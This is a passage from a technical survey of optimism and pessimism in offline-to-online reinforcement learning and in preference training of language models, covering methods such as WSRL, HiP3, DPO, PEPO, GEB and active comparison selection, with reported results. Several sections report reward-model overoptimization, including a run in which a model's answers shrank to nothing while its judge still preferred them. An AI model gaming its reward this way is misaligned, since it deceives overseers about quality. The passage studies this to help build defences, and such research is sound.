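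In seven simulated tasks without the old data, WSRL learned faster and performed better by the end than most of the other methods, although its performance also dipped at first. Without the warm-up, it did worse or varied much more between runs. Starting with 5,000 steps from the old records was less effective than collecting new ones. When Zhou and colleagues kept the warm-up but continued with Cal-QL instead of SAC, the agent learned much more slowly. This is the clearest evidence that continued pessimism can slow an agent's learning once its values are on the right scale.

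They also tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to fit a block into a frame. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. A version of RLPD for real robots, given the same records, succeeded in none after 50 minutes.

### Rebuilding the value estimates

Another option is to discard the pessimistic estimates before interaction begins. In *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024) keep the offline policy but train a new value network for it on the recorded data, using the online method's update rule without a penalty. The new estimates are "optimistic" only in the sense that they are not deliberately low; they include no bonus for uncertainty.

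The new network can overestimate actions that the policy rarely takes. When Luo and colleagues used it directly, performance fell sharply and didn't recover. They therefore treat the estimate for the policy's preferred action as reliable and limit the others. In the version for SAC, no action's value may exceed

value of the preferred action − α × ln(probability of the preferred action / probability of this action),

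where α is SAC's weight on randomness. If the preferred action has a value of 0.80 and a probability of 0.8, and another action has a probability of 0.1, the limit with α at 0.1 is 0.80 − 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.59.

During interaction, a further penalty keeps the policy close to the best version found so far. Choosing that version requires extra test runs, but using a recent version gave similar results in most environments.

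Luo and colleagues compared this method with Cal-QL and with Off2On, which starts interaction with an ensemble of pessimistic value networks. Over 12 sets of locomotion records, the average scores after 100,000 steps were 102.5 for their method, 100.4 for Off2On and 91.6 for Cal-QL. Off2On sometimes finished highest, but its performance often fell sharply at the start. On expert Hopper records, its score dropped from 111.6 to 92.1 and hadn't recovered by the end.

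The order may be different on harder exploration problems. In four medium and large mazes, the average score of Luo and colleagues' method rose from 43 to 58. In Nakamoto and colleagues' tests of four such mazes, Cal-QL's average rose from 47 to 95, though the two papers used different settings.

Hu and colleagues instead use an ensemble to approximate Thompson sampling, training its networks on random resamples of the data. They report that the agent explores well without a sudden drop in performance. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the offline value network and adds a second one for the online phase. It trains the second network before fine-tuning begins, because an untrained one could mislead the policy.

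The best remedy may depend on the starting point. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies problems by whether the pretrained policy performs better than, worse than or about the same as the recorded data. A good policy is worth preserving, but a poor one may need to change quickly, perhaps using the old data.

### A pool of policies from optimistic to pessimistic

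All these methods prepare a single policy before they know what the agent will face. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains many policies and lets the agent choose among them during interaction. The method, HiP3, works as follows:

1. Train several networks on the records to predict the next state and reward. Use the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts as the uncertainty u.
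2. Train policies on two goals, high predicted reward and high certainty, which is measured by e^(−u/1.5). Five main policies have target ratios between the two goals ranging from 9:1 to 1:9. Further training towards nearby ratios adds more, and the method keeps up to 100.
3. Try each policy once in the new task, for at most 500 steps, and keep the best five.
4. At every step, use a bandit algorithm to pick one of the five according to the current state, and train only that policy.

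The policies at the reward end of the range are "optimistic" only in that they largely ignore uncertainty, so in this report's terms they are close to greedy. The uncertainty measure also includes randomness in the environment, which more data wouldn't reduce. The bandit algorithm does use an optimistic bonus, but it learns from the immediate reward and ignores what a choice leads to later.

To find out whether optimism or pessimism works better, the HiP3 study fine-tuned the most optimistic and the most pessimistic policy from each of four pools, each separately for 100,000 steps. The online task was either the same as in the records or a version with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and different rewards. Scores use the scale of D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

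| Records | Same task, optimistic | Same task, pessimistic | Changed task, optimistic | Changed task, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed skill | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, mixed skill | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

The pessimistic policy did better on the same task in all four cases, and the optimistic one did better on the changed task, though one of those differences was only 1.5 points. The pessimistic policy probably did worse after the change because it relies on the places where the old predictions were most certain, and those predictions may no longer be right. The experiments covered two simulated robots and one combination of changes. They show that ignoring uncertainty can be better than avoiding it, but they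 didn't test whether seeking it out would be better still.

The main comparison used 12 datasets from three robots and 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. MBPO learns a model of the environment but starts without recorded data. PEX adds a new policy alongside the pretrained one.

| Method | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| AWAC | 59.6 | 44.9 |
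| PEX | 54.4 | 40.3 |
| IQL | 49.8 | 33.7 |
| CQL | 41.6 | 29.2 |

Much of HiP3's advantage over Cal-QL comes from learning a model. A version with the same model but a single policy averaged 64.0 on the changed tasks, about 20 points above Cal-QL. Keeping a pool of policies and choosing among them adds the other 13 points of HiP3's 33-point lead.

With still larger changes and six sets of records, HiP3 averaged 66.1 and WSRL 52.9. About 70% of that difference came from the random Hopper records, where WSRL scored 9.5.

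HiP3 also had more than 100,000 steps of interaction, since trying 100 policies for up to 500 steps each could add as many as 50,000. These extra trials don't explain most of its advantage, because the average on four changed tasks fell only from 82.1 to 78.4 when the study ranked the policies from the records instead. Early scores may also be a poor guide to which policy will improve most. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by using the limited interaction to find the policies that will perform best after fine-tuning.

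HiP3 doesn't remove the initial drop. In 24 runs, the agent took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its starting performance, and the slowest run took 38,000.

### A timed switch, a learned switch or none

WSRL shows that switching at a fixed time can work. Its agent stops being pessimistic after 5,000 steps, whatever it has found. The much worse result for CQL followed by SAC shows that timing isn't enough, but the two methods also differ in their networks, number of updates and use of old data. *GoldenStart* (2026) uses a milder timed switch. It penalizes the agent for departing from the recorded actions both offline and online, but with a different preset strength in each phase. It keeps the penalty because offline values are often too high, and changes its strength because too much imitation would prevent exploration.

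The evidence for a learned switch comes mainly from HiP3. With the same five policies, choosing by state did better on most tasks than using one fixed policy or a bandit that ignored the state. On average, the agent used its most common policy in only 42% of steps. These results support choosing a policy by state, but they don't show that the agent moves from pessimism to optimism over time. The study also doesn't test a fixed schedule for moving through the same five policies.

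RLPD and Cal-QL both do well without any switch. RLPD uses little or no pessimism from the start, and Cal-QL stays pessimistic throughout. HiP3's experiments don't include RLPD, Off2On or Luo and colleagues' method. However, nine of its datasets with unchanged tasks also appear in Luo and colleagues' experiments, with the same number of fine-tuning steps. On those nine, the published averages are 99.3 for Off2On, 98.8 for Luo and colleagues' method and 93.2 for HiP3. Cal-QL, which both papers tested, averaged 86.9 in one and 84.3 in the other, so the settings seem roughly comparable. HiP3's lead on unchanged tasks might therefore disappear against stronger competitors, and nobody has tested those competitors on its changed tasks.

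None of these experiments limits how much reward the agent may lose compared with the behaviour policy, whereas OTO does so for bandits. Apart from the work on the robot arm, they also take place in simulators, where a robot that falls during the initial drop in performance can start again.

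## Optimism and pessimism in training language models on preferences

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as its state and a complete answer as its action. In training, the interaction usually ends after one answer, so most of the theory treats the problem as a contextual bandit. The main difference is that the learner gets comparisons instead of rewards, because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one.

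### From comparisons to a policy

The standard model of these choices, Bradley–Terry, assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r and that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts r, to the comparisons. They then train the language model to maximise

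average predicted reward − λ × KL(policy, reference policy).

The *reference policy* is usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is the KL divergence described earlier, with λ in place of τ, so the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × e^(reward/λ).

Suppose the reference policy gives three answers with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and their rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. With λ at 0.5, the best policy gives them with probabilities of 86.8%, 10.6% and 2.6%. With λ at 0.1, the probabilities become 34.2%, 9.3% and 56.5%. A large λ therefore keeps the learned policy close to the reference policy even when another answer is known to be better.

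*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, removes the separate reward model. The formula for the best policy π also works backwards, because it implies that an answer's reward is λ ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore trains the policy directly, by minimising the average over all comparisons of

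−ln σ(λ ln[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − λ ln[π(l)/π_ref(l)]),

where w is the answer that won and l the one that lost. With λ at 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's raises the predicted chance of the recorded choice from 50% to 53%.

Training on a fixed set of comparisons is offline learning. The behaviour policy is whatever wrote the answers, which need not be the reference policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. Training is online if the current model keeps writing new answers for people to compare.

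### How training exploits the reward model's errors

In the earlier example of ten equally good arms, the highest of the ten noisy estimates is too high by about 1.54 standard deviations. With 512 equally good answers, the highest estimate is too high by about 3.0 standard deviations. A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of answers, and training finds larger errors as it searches through more of them.

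*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training moved the policy away from the reference policy, the gold reward at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then fell, while the score from the learned reward model kept rising. Adding a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

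DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the quality of its answers with the formula

d(a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b are constants. If a is three times b, quality peaks at a divergence of about 55 and is back to its starting level at about 400. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly took the reward model as given, and didn't ask how much divergence a particular set of comparisons can support.

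As in the earlier examples, the KL penalty does not depend on how much evidence supports an estimate. Always giving an answer that the original model would give one time in a million adds only about 14 to the divergence. With λ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.7, so overestimating the answer's reward by more than that can make it look worthwhile.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to *best-of-N* sampling, where a language model generates N answers and a reward model picks one. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its prediction error is large for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward. Exploration methods for online agents often add the same kind of error as a bonus.

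The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any N.

| Score used to pick the answer | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus error | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
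| Error only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Subtracting the error helped on all three sets of problems, even though the small network had trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But on the other two sets, ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer worked better. This resembles the rule of picking the most-played arm, which works well when the behaviour policy is already good. The results are therefore strong evidence against trusting this reward model on unusual answers, but weaker evidence that its scores help once those answers are excluded.

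A more common way to measure uncertainty is to train an *ensemble* of reward models and see how much they disagree. The learner's reward can be the models' mean score, their lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from a soft form of worst-case reasoning.

Suppose the learner believes that an answer's reward has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ². An imaginary adversary may replace this belief with a worse one, but must pay λ times the KL divergence between the two. Lowering the mean by s, with the variance unchanged, gives a divergence of s²/(2σ²), so the answer's value becomes

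μ − s + λs²/(2σ²).

This is lowest when s = σ²/λ, where it equals

μ − σ²/λ + σ²/(2λ) = μ − σ²/(2λ).

Changing the shape of the distribution as well can't lower the value further. If the imaginary opponent instead tries to raise the value, and its penalty is subtracted from the value, the same steps give μ + σ²/(2λ), so pessimism and optimism again differ only in the sign of the second term.

Take one answer with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and another with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With λ at 0.1, their pessimistic values are 0.20 and 0.85, and their optimistic ones are 1.80 and 0.95. With λ at 1, the pessimistic values are 0.92 and 0.895, so even the pessimist prefers the first answer. As λ grows, the rule approaches the plain mean. As λ approaches zero, the general form of the rule,

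−λ ln(average of e^(−r/λ)),

approaches the lowest score in the ensemble.

The adversary's λ can differ from the λ in the training objective, but Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity, which leaves no extra number to tune. The resulting pessimistic value is not a confidence bound. With σ and λ both at 0.1, the penalty is 0.05, or half a standard deviation, so the true reward could easily be lower.

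The Gaussian formula can also be far too pessimistic. If eight out of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and two score it at 0, the general rule with λ at 0.1 gives 0.16. The Gaussian formula gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also unreliable, with a typical error of 71% for five models, and all the members may share the same mistake. Hahami and colleagues report that pessimistic ensembles helped in earlier experiments, but their own paper is theoretical.

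### A pessimistic version of DPO

Barla and colleagues build pessimism into DPO with a method called PEPO, which needs neither a reward model nor knowledge of who wrote the answers:

1. Divide the comparisons into L equal parts and train a separate policy on each, using a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss.
2. For each possible answer, take the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, after an adjustment that puts the policies on a common scale.
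3. Rescale these lowest probabilities so that they add up to 1.

If one policy gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, the lower probability for each answer is 50%, 10% and 10%. If we ignore the adjustment, PEPO then gives the answers with probabilities of 71%, 14% and 14%, which favours the answer on which the policies agree.

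There are too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities, but the method can still sample from this distribution. It draws an answer from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that answer, divided by the probability given by the policy it was drawn from. If it rejects the answer, it draws again. In the example, it accepts 70% of draws. Many rejections mean that the policies disagree, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could then reply that it doesn't know.

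PEPO provably competes with any policy whose answers the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy. But PEPO's error bound grows with the number of possible answers, which is enormous for real text. The proof also needs a large ensemble, with 35 policies for ten prompts with ten answers each and a 5% chance of failure. In the experiments, PEPO worked best with two or three policies, because each extra policy leaves less data for the others.

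In those experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. PEPO also did better than two other pessimistic versions of DPO when each method was at its best. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's win rate was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% for χ²PO and 69.7% for DPO with an added imitation term. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the win rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%, in the same order.

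χ²PO strengthens the reference penalty instead of using an ensemble. For the policy that always gives a one-in-a-million answer, its extra term is about a million, compared with 14 for the KL divergence. Its guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote the answers, which was false here, and PEPO's lead narrows when that assumption is true. PEPO has the practical drawback that its result is a sampling procedure and not a single network, so developers can't easily train it further. The large experiments also used a faster approximation that combines the policies one word fragment at a time.

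### Bonuses for unexplored answers

If people can compare new answers during training, the learner has a reason to try answers it is unsure about. Standard online training relies on the policy's randomness to produce them. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a bonus to DPO and presents the resulting method, XPO, as the first practical one for this setting with a proof that it explores efficiently. The bonus lowers the probability of answers that the reference policy typically gives, which leaves more probability for others.

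In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) found a flaw in the theory behind several such bonuses. The usual formula trains the reward model to make the best achievable value of the training objective high, so that its estimates will be optimistic where it has no data. But comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt raises the bonus by 5 without changing the policy or the fit to the comparisons. Under the KL penalty, the formula therefore doesn't encourage exploration.

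Under several other penalties, the uncorrected bonus does harm, because it pulls the policy towards answers that the reference policy already gives often. Li and colleagues tested it with two such penalties and two language models, and found that it lowered the win rate in three of the four cases. XPO and two similar methods, SELM and VPO, partly avoid the problem because their implementations depart from the formula.

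The proposed repair, GEB, makes the bonus push hardest against the reference policy's most common answers. In its simplest version for the KL penalty, the bonus is

−(average of π(answer) over answers drawn from the reference policy).

If the reference policy gives one answer half the time and another 0.1% of the time, this pushes the first down 500 times as hard as the second. The table shows percentage win rates against the starting model after three rounds of training with the KL penalty. A reward model stood in for human judges.

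| Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, new answers each round | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

These gains are small. The difference was larger when the model was trained on 12,000 mathematics problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts. Exploration should matter most on such problems, because the reference model rarely produces a correct answer. With GEB, the trained model solved 28 to 29% of AIME 2025 competition problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 23% with DPO. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, the shares were 65 to 66% and 58%. The test didn't include XPO, SELM or VPO, so it is stronger evidence for using a bonus than for choosing GEB in particular.

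GEB treats an answer as uncertain if the reference policy rarely gives it. This is a rough substitute for a confidence width, because an answer can remain rare under the reference policy even after people have compared it a thousand times. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead bases the bonus on the comparisons collected so far. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues model the uncertainty of the reward directly and use it to choose which answers people compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched ordinary offline training on 200,000. It also changed how the language model learns from each comparison, so exploration may account for only part of the reduction in comparisons.

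### Why greedy sampling can be enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner may need neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty. In each round, their method draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and a person compares them. The learner then refits its reward estimate to all the comparisons and adopts the policy that would be best if that estimate were exact. The method is greedy because it ignores uncertainty, but the policy still chooses its answers at random.

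The proof relies on the reference penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then e^(reward/λ) lies between 1 and e^(1/λ), and so does the average that rescales the probabilities. Every policy that could be optimal therefore gives each answer between e^(−1/λ) and e^(1/λ) times its reference probability. When λ is 1, this range is 0.37 to 2.7 times.

The ordinary greedy learner described earlier could abandon the better of two arms after one failure, but this one can't. If the reference policy pulls both arms equally often and the estimates are 0.5 and 0, a learner with λ = 1 still pulls the arm that looks worse 38% of the time. It therefore soon finds out if it has ranked the arms wrongly.

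Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a short proof that the regret grows only logarithmically:

1. The loss in each round is at most 1/λ times the average squared error in the estimated rewards. The error counts only through its square, as in the smooth problems described earlier.
2. The squared errors under all the policies used so far add up to at most some number c, which grows very slowly. After t rounds, the average is at most c/t.
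3. No candidate policy gives an answer more than e^(2/λ) times as often as an earlier policy did. The squared error under the new policy is therefore at most e^(2/λ)c/t.
4. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about ln T, so total regret is of order (1/λ)e^(2/λ) × c ln T.

Offline, if the data cover the reference policy's answers, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy is proportional to 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε², so halving the gap takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove the logarithmic rate for a broad class of penalties, not only the KL penalty, although their algorithm with that guarantee uses an optimistic bonus.

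In simulations with six possible answers and λ set to 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy and optimistic learners improved at nearly the same rate, though the greedy learner had slightly higher regret. Greedy sampling also takes much less computation because it doesn't need a valid confidence width, which is difficult to compute for a large network.

These results don't contradict the √T limit for ordinary bandits, because their regret includes the reference penalty. This regret compares the learner with the best penalised policy, which may give mediocre answers much of the time. When regret counts only reward, *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) adds a term of up to λDT to the bound for a related model, where D measures how far the best policy is from the reference policy. With λ at 0.1 and D at 2, that allows a loss of 0.2 in every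 round, however much the learner knows.

A learner that only has to identify the best answer can do better. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures the loss from always giving the answer with the highest estimated reward. Under some conditions, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however long online learning continues, and offline the expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. This is because small errors in the estimates don't matter once the best answer ranks first. The results require the best answer to lead every other answer by some fixed margin, a condition that fails if two paraphrases tie for best. "Best" here means best among the answers the reference policy might give.

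### When the reference policy explores too little

The factor e^(2/λ) is 7.4 when λ is 1, but 485 million when λ is 0.1. A weak penalty (small λ) lets the policy concentrate on whatever looks best, so greedy sampling loses its built-in exploration. In the two-arm example, a learner with λ = 0.05 pulls the worse-looking arm about once in 22,000 rounds.

Wang and colleagues compare their bound for a greedy learner with one for an optimistic learner. The optimistic bound replaces e^(2/λ) ln T with a number d, which measures roughly how often a new observation can reveal an error that earlier ones did not. For the greedy bound to be better over 10,000 rounds, d must exceed about 68 when λ is 1, 500 when λ is 0.5, and 4 billion when λ is 0.1.

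They also ran both learners on a small problem with three contexts and three actions, for 5,000 rounds at each of ten settings of λ between 2 and 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, but the optimistic learner did better when the penalty was weak.

A weak penalty does the most harm when good answers are rare. Suppose the reference policy gives the only correct answer one time in a million, and that answer has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. With λ at 1, the best penalised policy gives the correct answer less than three times in a million, so a learner that never finds it loses almost no penalised reward. With λ at 0.05, the best policy gives it 99.8% of the time, and a learner that misses it loses about 0.31 in penalised reward per round. Yet if the learner has no evidence favouring that answer, greedy sampling will take about a million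 draws to produce it once.

A bonus can shorten this search by moving probability away from common answers. If the reference policy never gives the correct answer, no bonus added to the reward can help, because the KL penalty keeps that answer's probability at zero. Someone would have to supply the answer, for example by writing a demonstration and retraining the reference policy on it.

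## Choosing what to ask people in preference training

In preference training, exploring and asking partly overlap, because the language model explores by proposing answers and a person then says which of two is better. An exploratory bonus changes which answers the model writes. Developers can also leave the answers unchanged and choose more carefully which pairs to show, how many comparisons to pay for, and whether a person or another model judges them.

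### Picking two answers that could each be the best

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested several ways of choosing pairs. Their learner starts with a set of prompts, a small language model (Google's Gemini Nano) and an ensemble of ten reward models. The rule that worked best, *double Thompson sampling*, goes through these steps:

1. For each prompt, have the language model write 100 candidate answers.
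2. Draw one of the ten reward models at random and take the answer it scores highest.
3. Draw again and take the answer that this reward model scores highest. If it is the same answer, keep drawing, and after 30 failed attempts take a random candidate.
4. Ask the rater which of the two answers is better.
5. After every 32 comparisons, train the ensemble further on examples from the latest 3,200.

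A rival rule, *infomax*, has each reward model in the ensemble predict the chance that a person would prefer one answer to another, then picks the pair of answers for which these predictions vary most.

| Answer | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −3 |
| D | −3 | 0 |

Infomax selects C and D for the rater to compare, because the two models disagree most about that pair. One gives C a 95% chance of beating D and the other gives it 5%, while their chances for A against B are 73% and 27%. But both models already rate C and D below A and B, so the rater's reply won't help to find the best answer. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B. In the experiments, infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, and Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that this was because it selected pairs that didn't help to find the best answer.

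Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the result of 30,000 comparisons between randomly sampled answers. It also did much better than a rule that favoured answers with high estimated rewards but ignored uncertainty, so the saving didn't come only from asking about good answers.

The rater, however, was a larger reward model, not a person. It had been trained on human choices, and its replies included some randomness. When shown the same pair twice, it chose the same answer about 62% of the time, roughly the rate expected if people split 75 to 25 on every pair. The language model also stayed fixed throughout. The finished system generated 100 answers and returned the one with the highest estimated reward.

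Asghari and colleagues, whose method used a tenth of the comparisons to match the results of offline training, did train the language model. They used infomax, with 16 answers per prompt and an ensemble of 100. For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, infomax chose the answers "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the learner would have gained almost no information from a rater's choice between them.

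Part of their saving came from learning online. A version that showed the rater a random pair from the 16 answers also did much better than offline training, though not as well as infomax. Their projected 1,000-fold saving is extrapolated to a million comparisons, and their rater was simulated too.

### When random pairs do better

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, got the opposite result with online DPO. Their active rule first selects the prompts for which the model's answers are least predictable. From those prompts, it then picks the pairs of answers whose rewards differ most according to the model being trained. The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model, averaged over three runs. The same AI judge labels the pairs and scores the result. Beaver is a reward model trained for safety.

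| Task and judge | Model | Random pairs | Active rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Following instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 |

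Random pairs beat the active rule in all six comparisons with judges from the GPT-5 family. The active rule also took 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds versus 9. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's answers already vary enough for a random pair to be informative.

The active rule's main success was preventing some collapses. With Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, random selection lowered accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while the active rule left it unchanged. The runs behind that average varied widely because only some of them collapsed. But the protection wasn't reliable. In one of the instruction-following tests with a weak judge, the active rule lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, while random selection raised it by 1.1.

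These results are weaker evidence against double Thompson sampling or infomax, because the active rule doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. Unpredictable answers may only mean that a prompt allows many good replies, and a large difference in estimated reward means the model already strongly favours one answer. Oh and colleagues tested no other active rule and no model with more than 7 billion parameters.

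### Choosing the judge

A large AI judge costs less than a person, and a small reward model costs less still. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a small reward model to judge most pairs and send the rest to DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons before it answers.

The small model can be unsure because people would disagree about a pair, or because the pair is unlike anything in its training data. A better judge can't remove the disagreement, so only the second kind of uncertainty is a reason to pay for one. Xu and colleagues measure it by

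√(1 + λφᵀΣφ),

where φ is the small model's numerical description of the pair, λ is a constant and Σ shrinks in directions that the training data cover. The second term has the same form as the square of PEVI's penalty in linear problems, but here it leads to a query.

On RM-Bench, a test of whether a judge can tell correct answers from well-styled wrong ones, the small model alone was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave an accuracy of 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for sending the same number of random pairs. The uncertain pairs took longer to judge, but sending them was still more accurate than sending random pairs when both methods used the same computing time.

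The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used these judgements to train a language model. The trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 28.1% with the small model alone. When about 18% of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, the win rate was 28.5% with random routing and 29.8% with uncertainty-based routing.

Other measures of uncertainty can work badly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns against calling a stronger judge just because a weak judge gives two answers similar scores. On 500 prompts, that rule captured 5% of the gain available from ideal routing. Asking the weak judge for a confidence interval and sending cases with wide intervals to the stronger judge captured 26%.

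Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, split the labelling of comparisons between an AI judge and people. GPT-4o first labels the better response in every pair, and a reward model is trained on these labels. If the reward model then scores the response labelled better only slightly above the other, or below it, the label is probably wrong. People check some of those pairs, and the cycle repeats with a new reward model. If the response labelled better scores far below the other, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.

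The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model on conversations and on summaries of online posts, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels used for training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

RLTHF may beat full human labelling because it leaves out doubtful labels, and human labels contain mistakes too. Choosing the right pairs for people to label wasn't enough by itself. The full method also repeats each human label several times in the training data and discards the AI labels most likely to be wrong. In a separate test on conversations, the reward model's accuracy after five rounds was 87.7% with the full method, 75.8% with human labels but without those two steps, and 75.7% with no human labels.

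### Asking for a judgement or for an action

The mentor in the earlier sections says what to do before the agent acts, so a query can prevent a mistake. A preference rater usually works during training and compares answers the model has already written. The comparison can make similar mistakes less likely later, but the trained model normally can't query the rater when it gets an unfamiliar request.

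The rater also doesn't supply an answer. If both candidates are wrong, the rater can only say which is less bad, whereas a mentor could demonstrate a correct one. But Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that judging is easier than writing. A person may recognise an excellent answer that they could not have written, so comparisons can take a model beyond its raters' abilities. Plaut and colleagues' agent can't improve on its mentor in this way because it only copies the mentor's actions.

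Plaut and colleagues also require a mentor who gives the same answer whenever the same state recurs. Preference training can tolerate inconsistent answers, since the Bradley–Terry model treats each choice as partly random, but it needs more of them. If people split 75 to 25 on a pair, the majority of nine votes matches the wider preference about 95% of the time, but a 55 to 45 split needs about 270 votes for the same reliability. Paying for that many is rarely worthwhile, because the split corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.2. A reward model can also learn from votes on similar pairs, so it doesn't need enough votes to settle each pair separately.

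More replies don't correct an error that the judge makes consistently. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the model's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters until all 16 sampled answers were empty by step 500. The judge still preferred the trained model to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

### Why a penalty towards an imitator may fail

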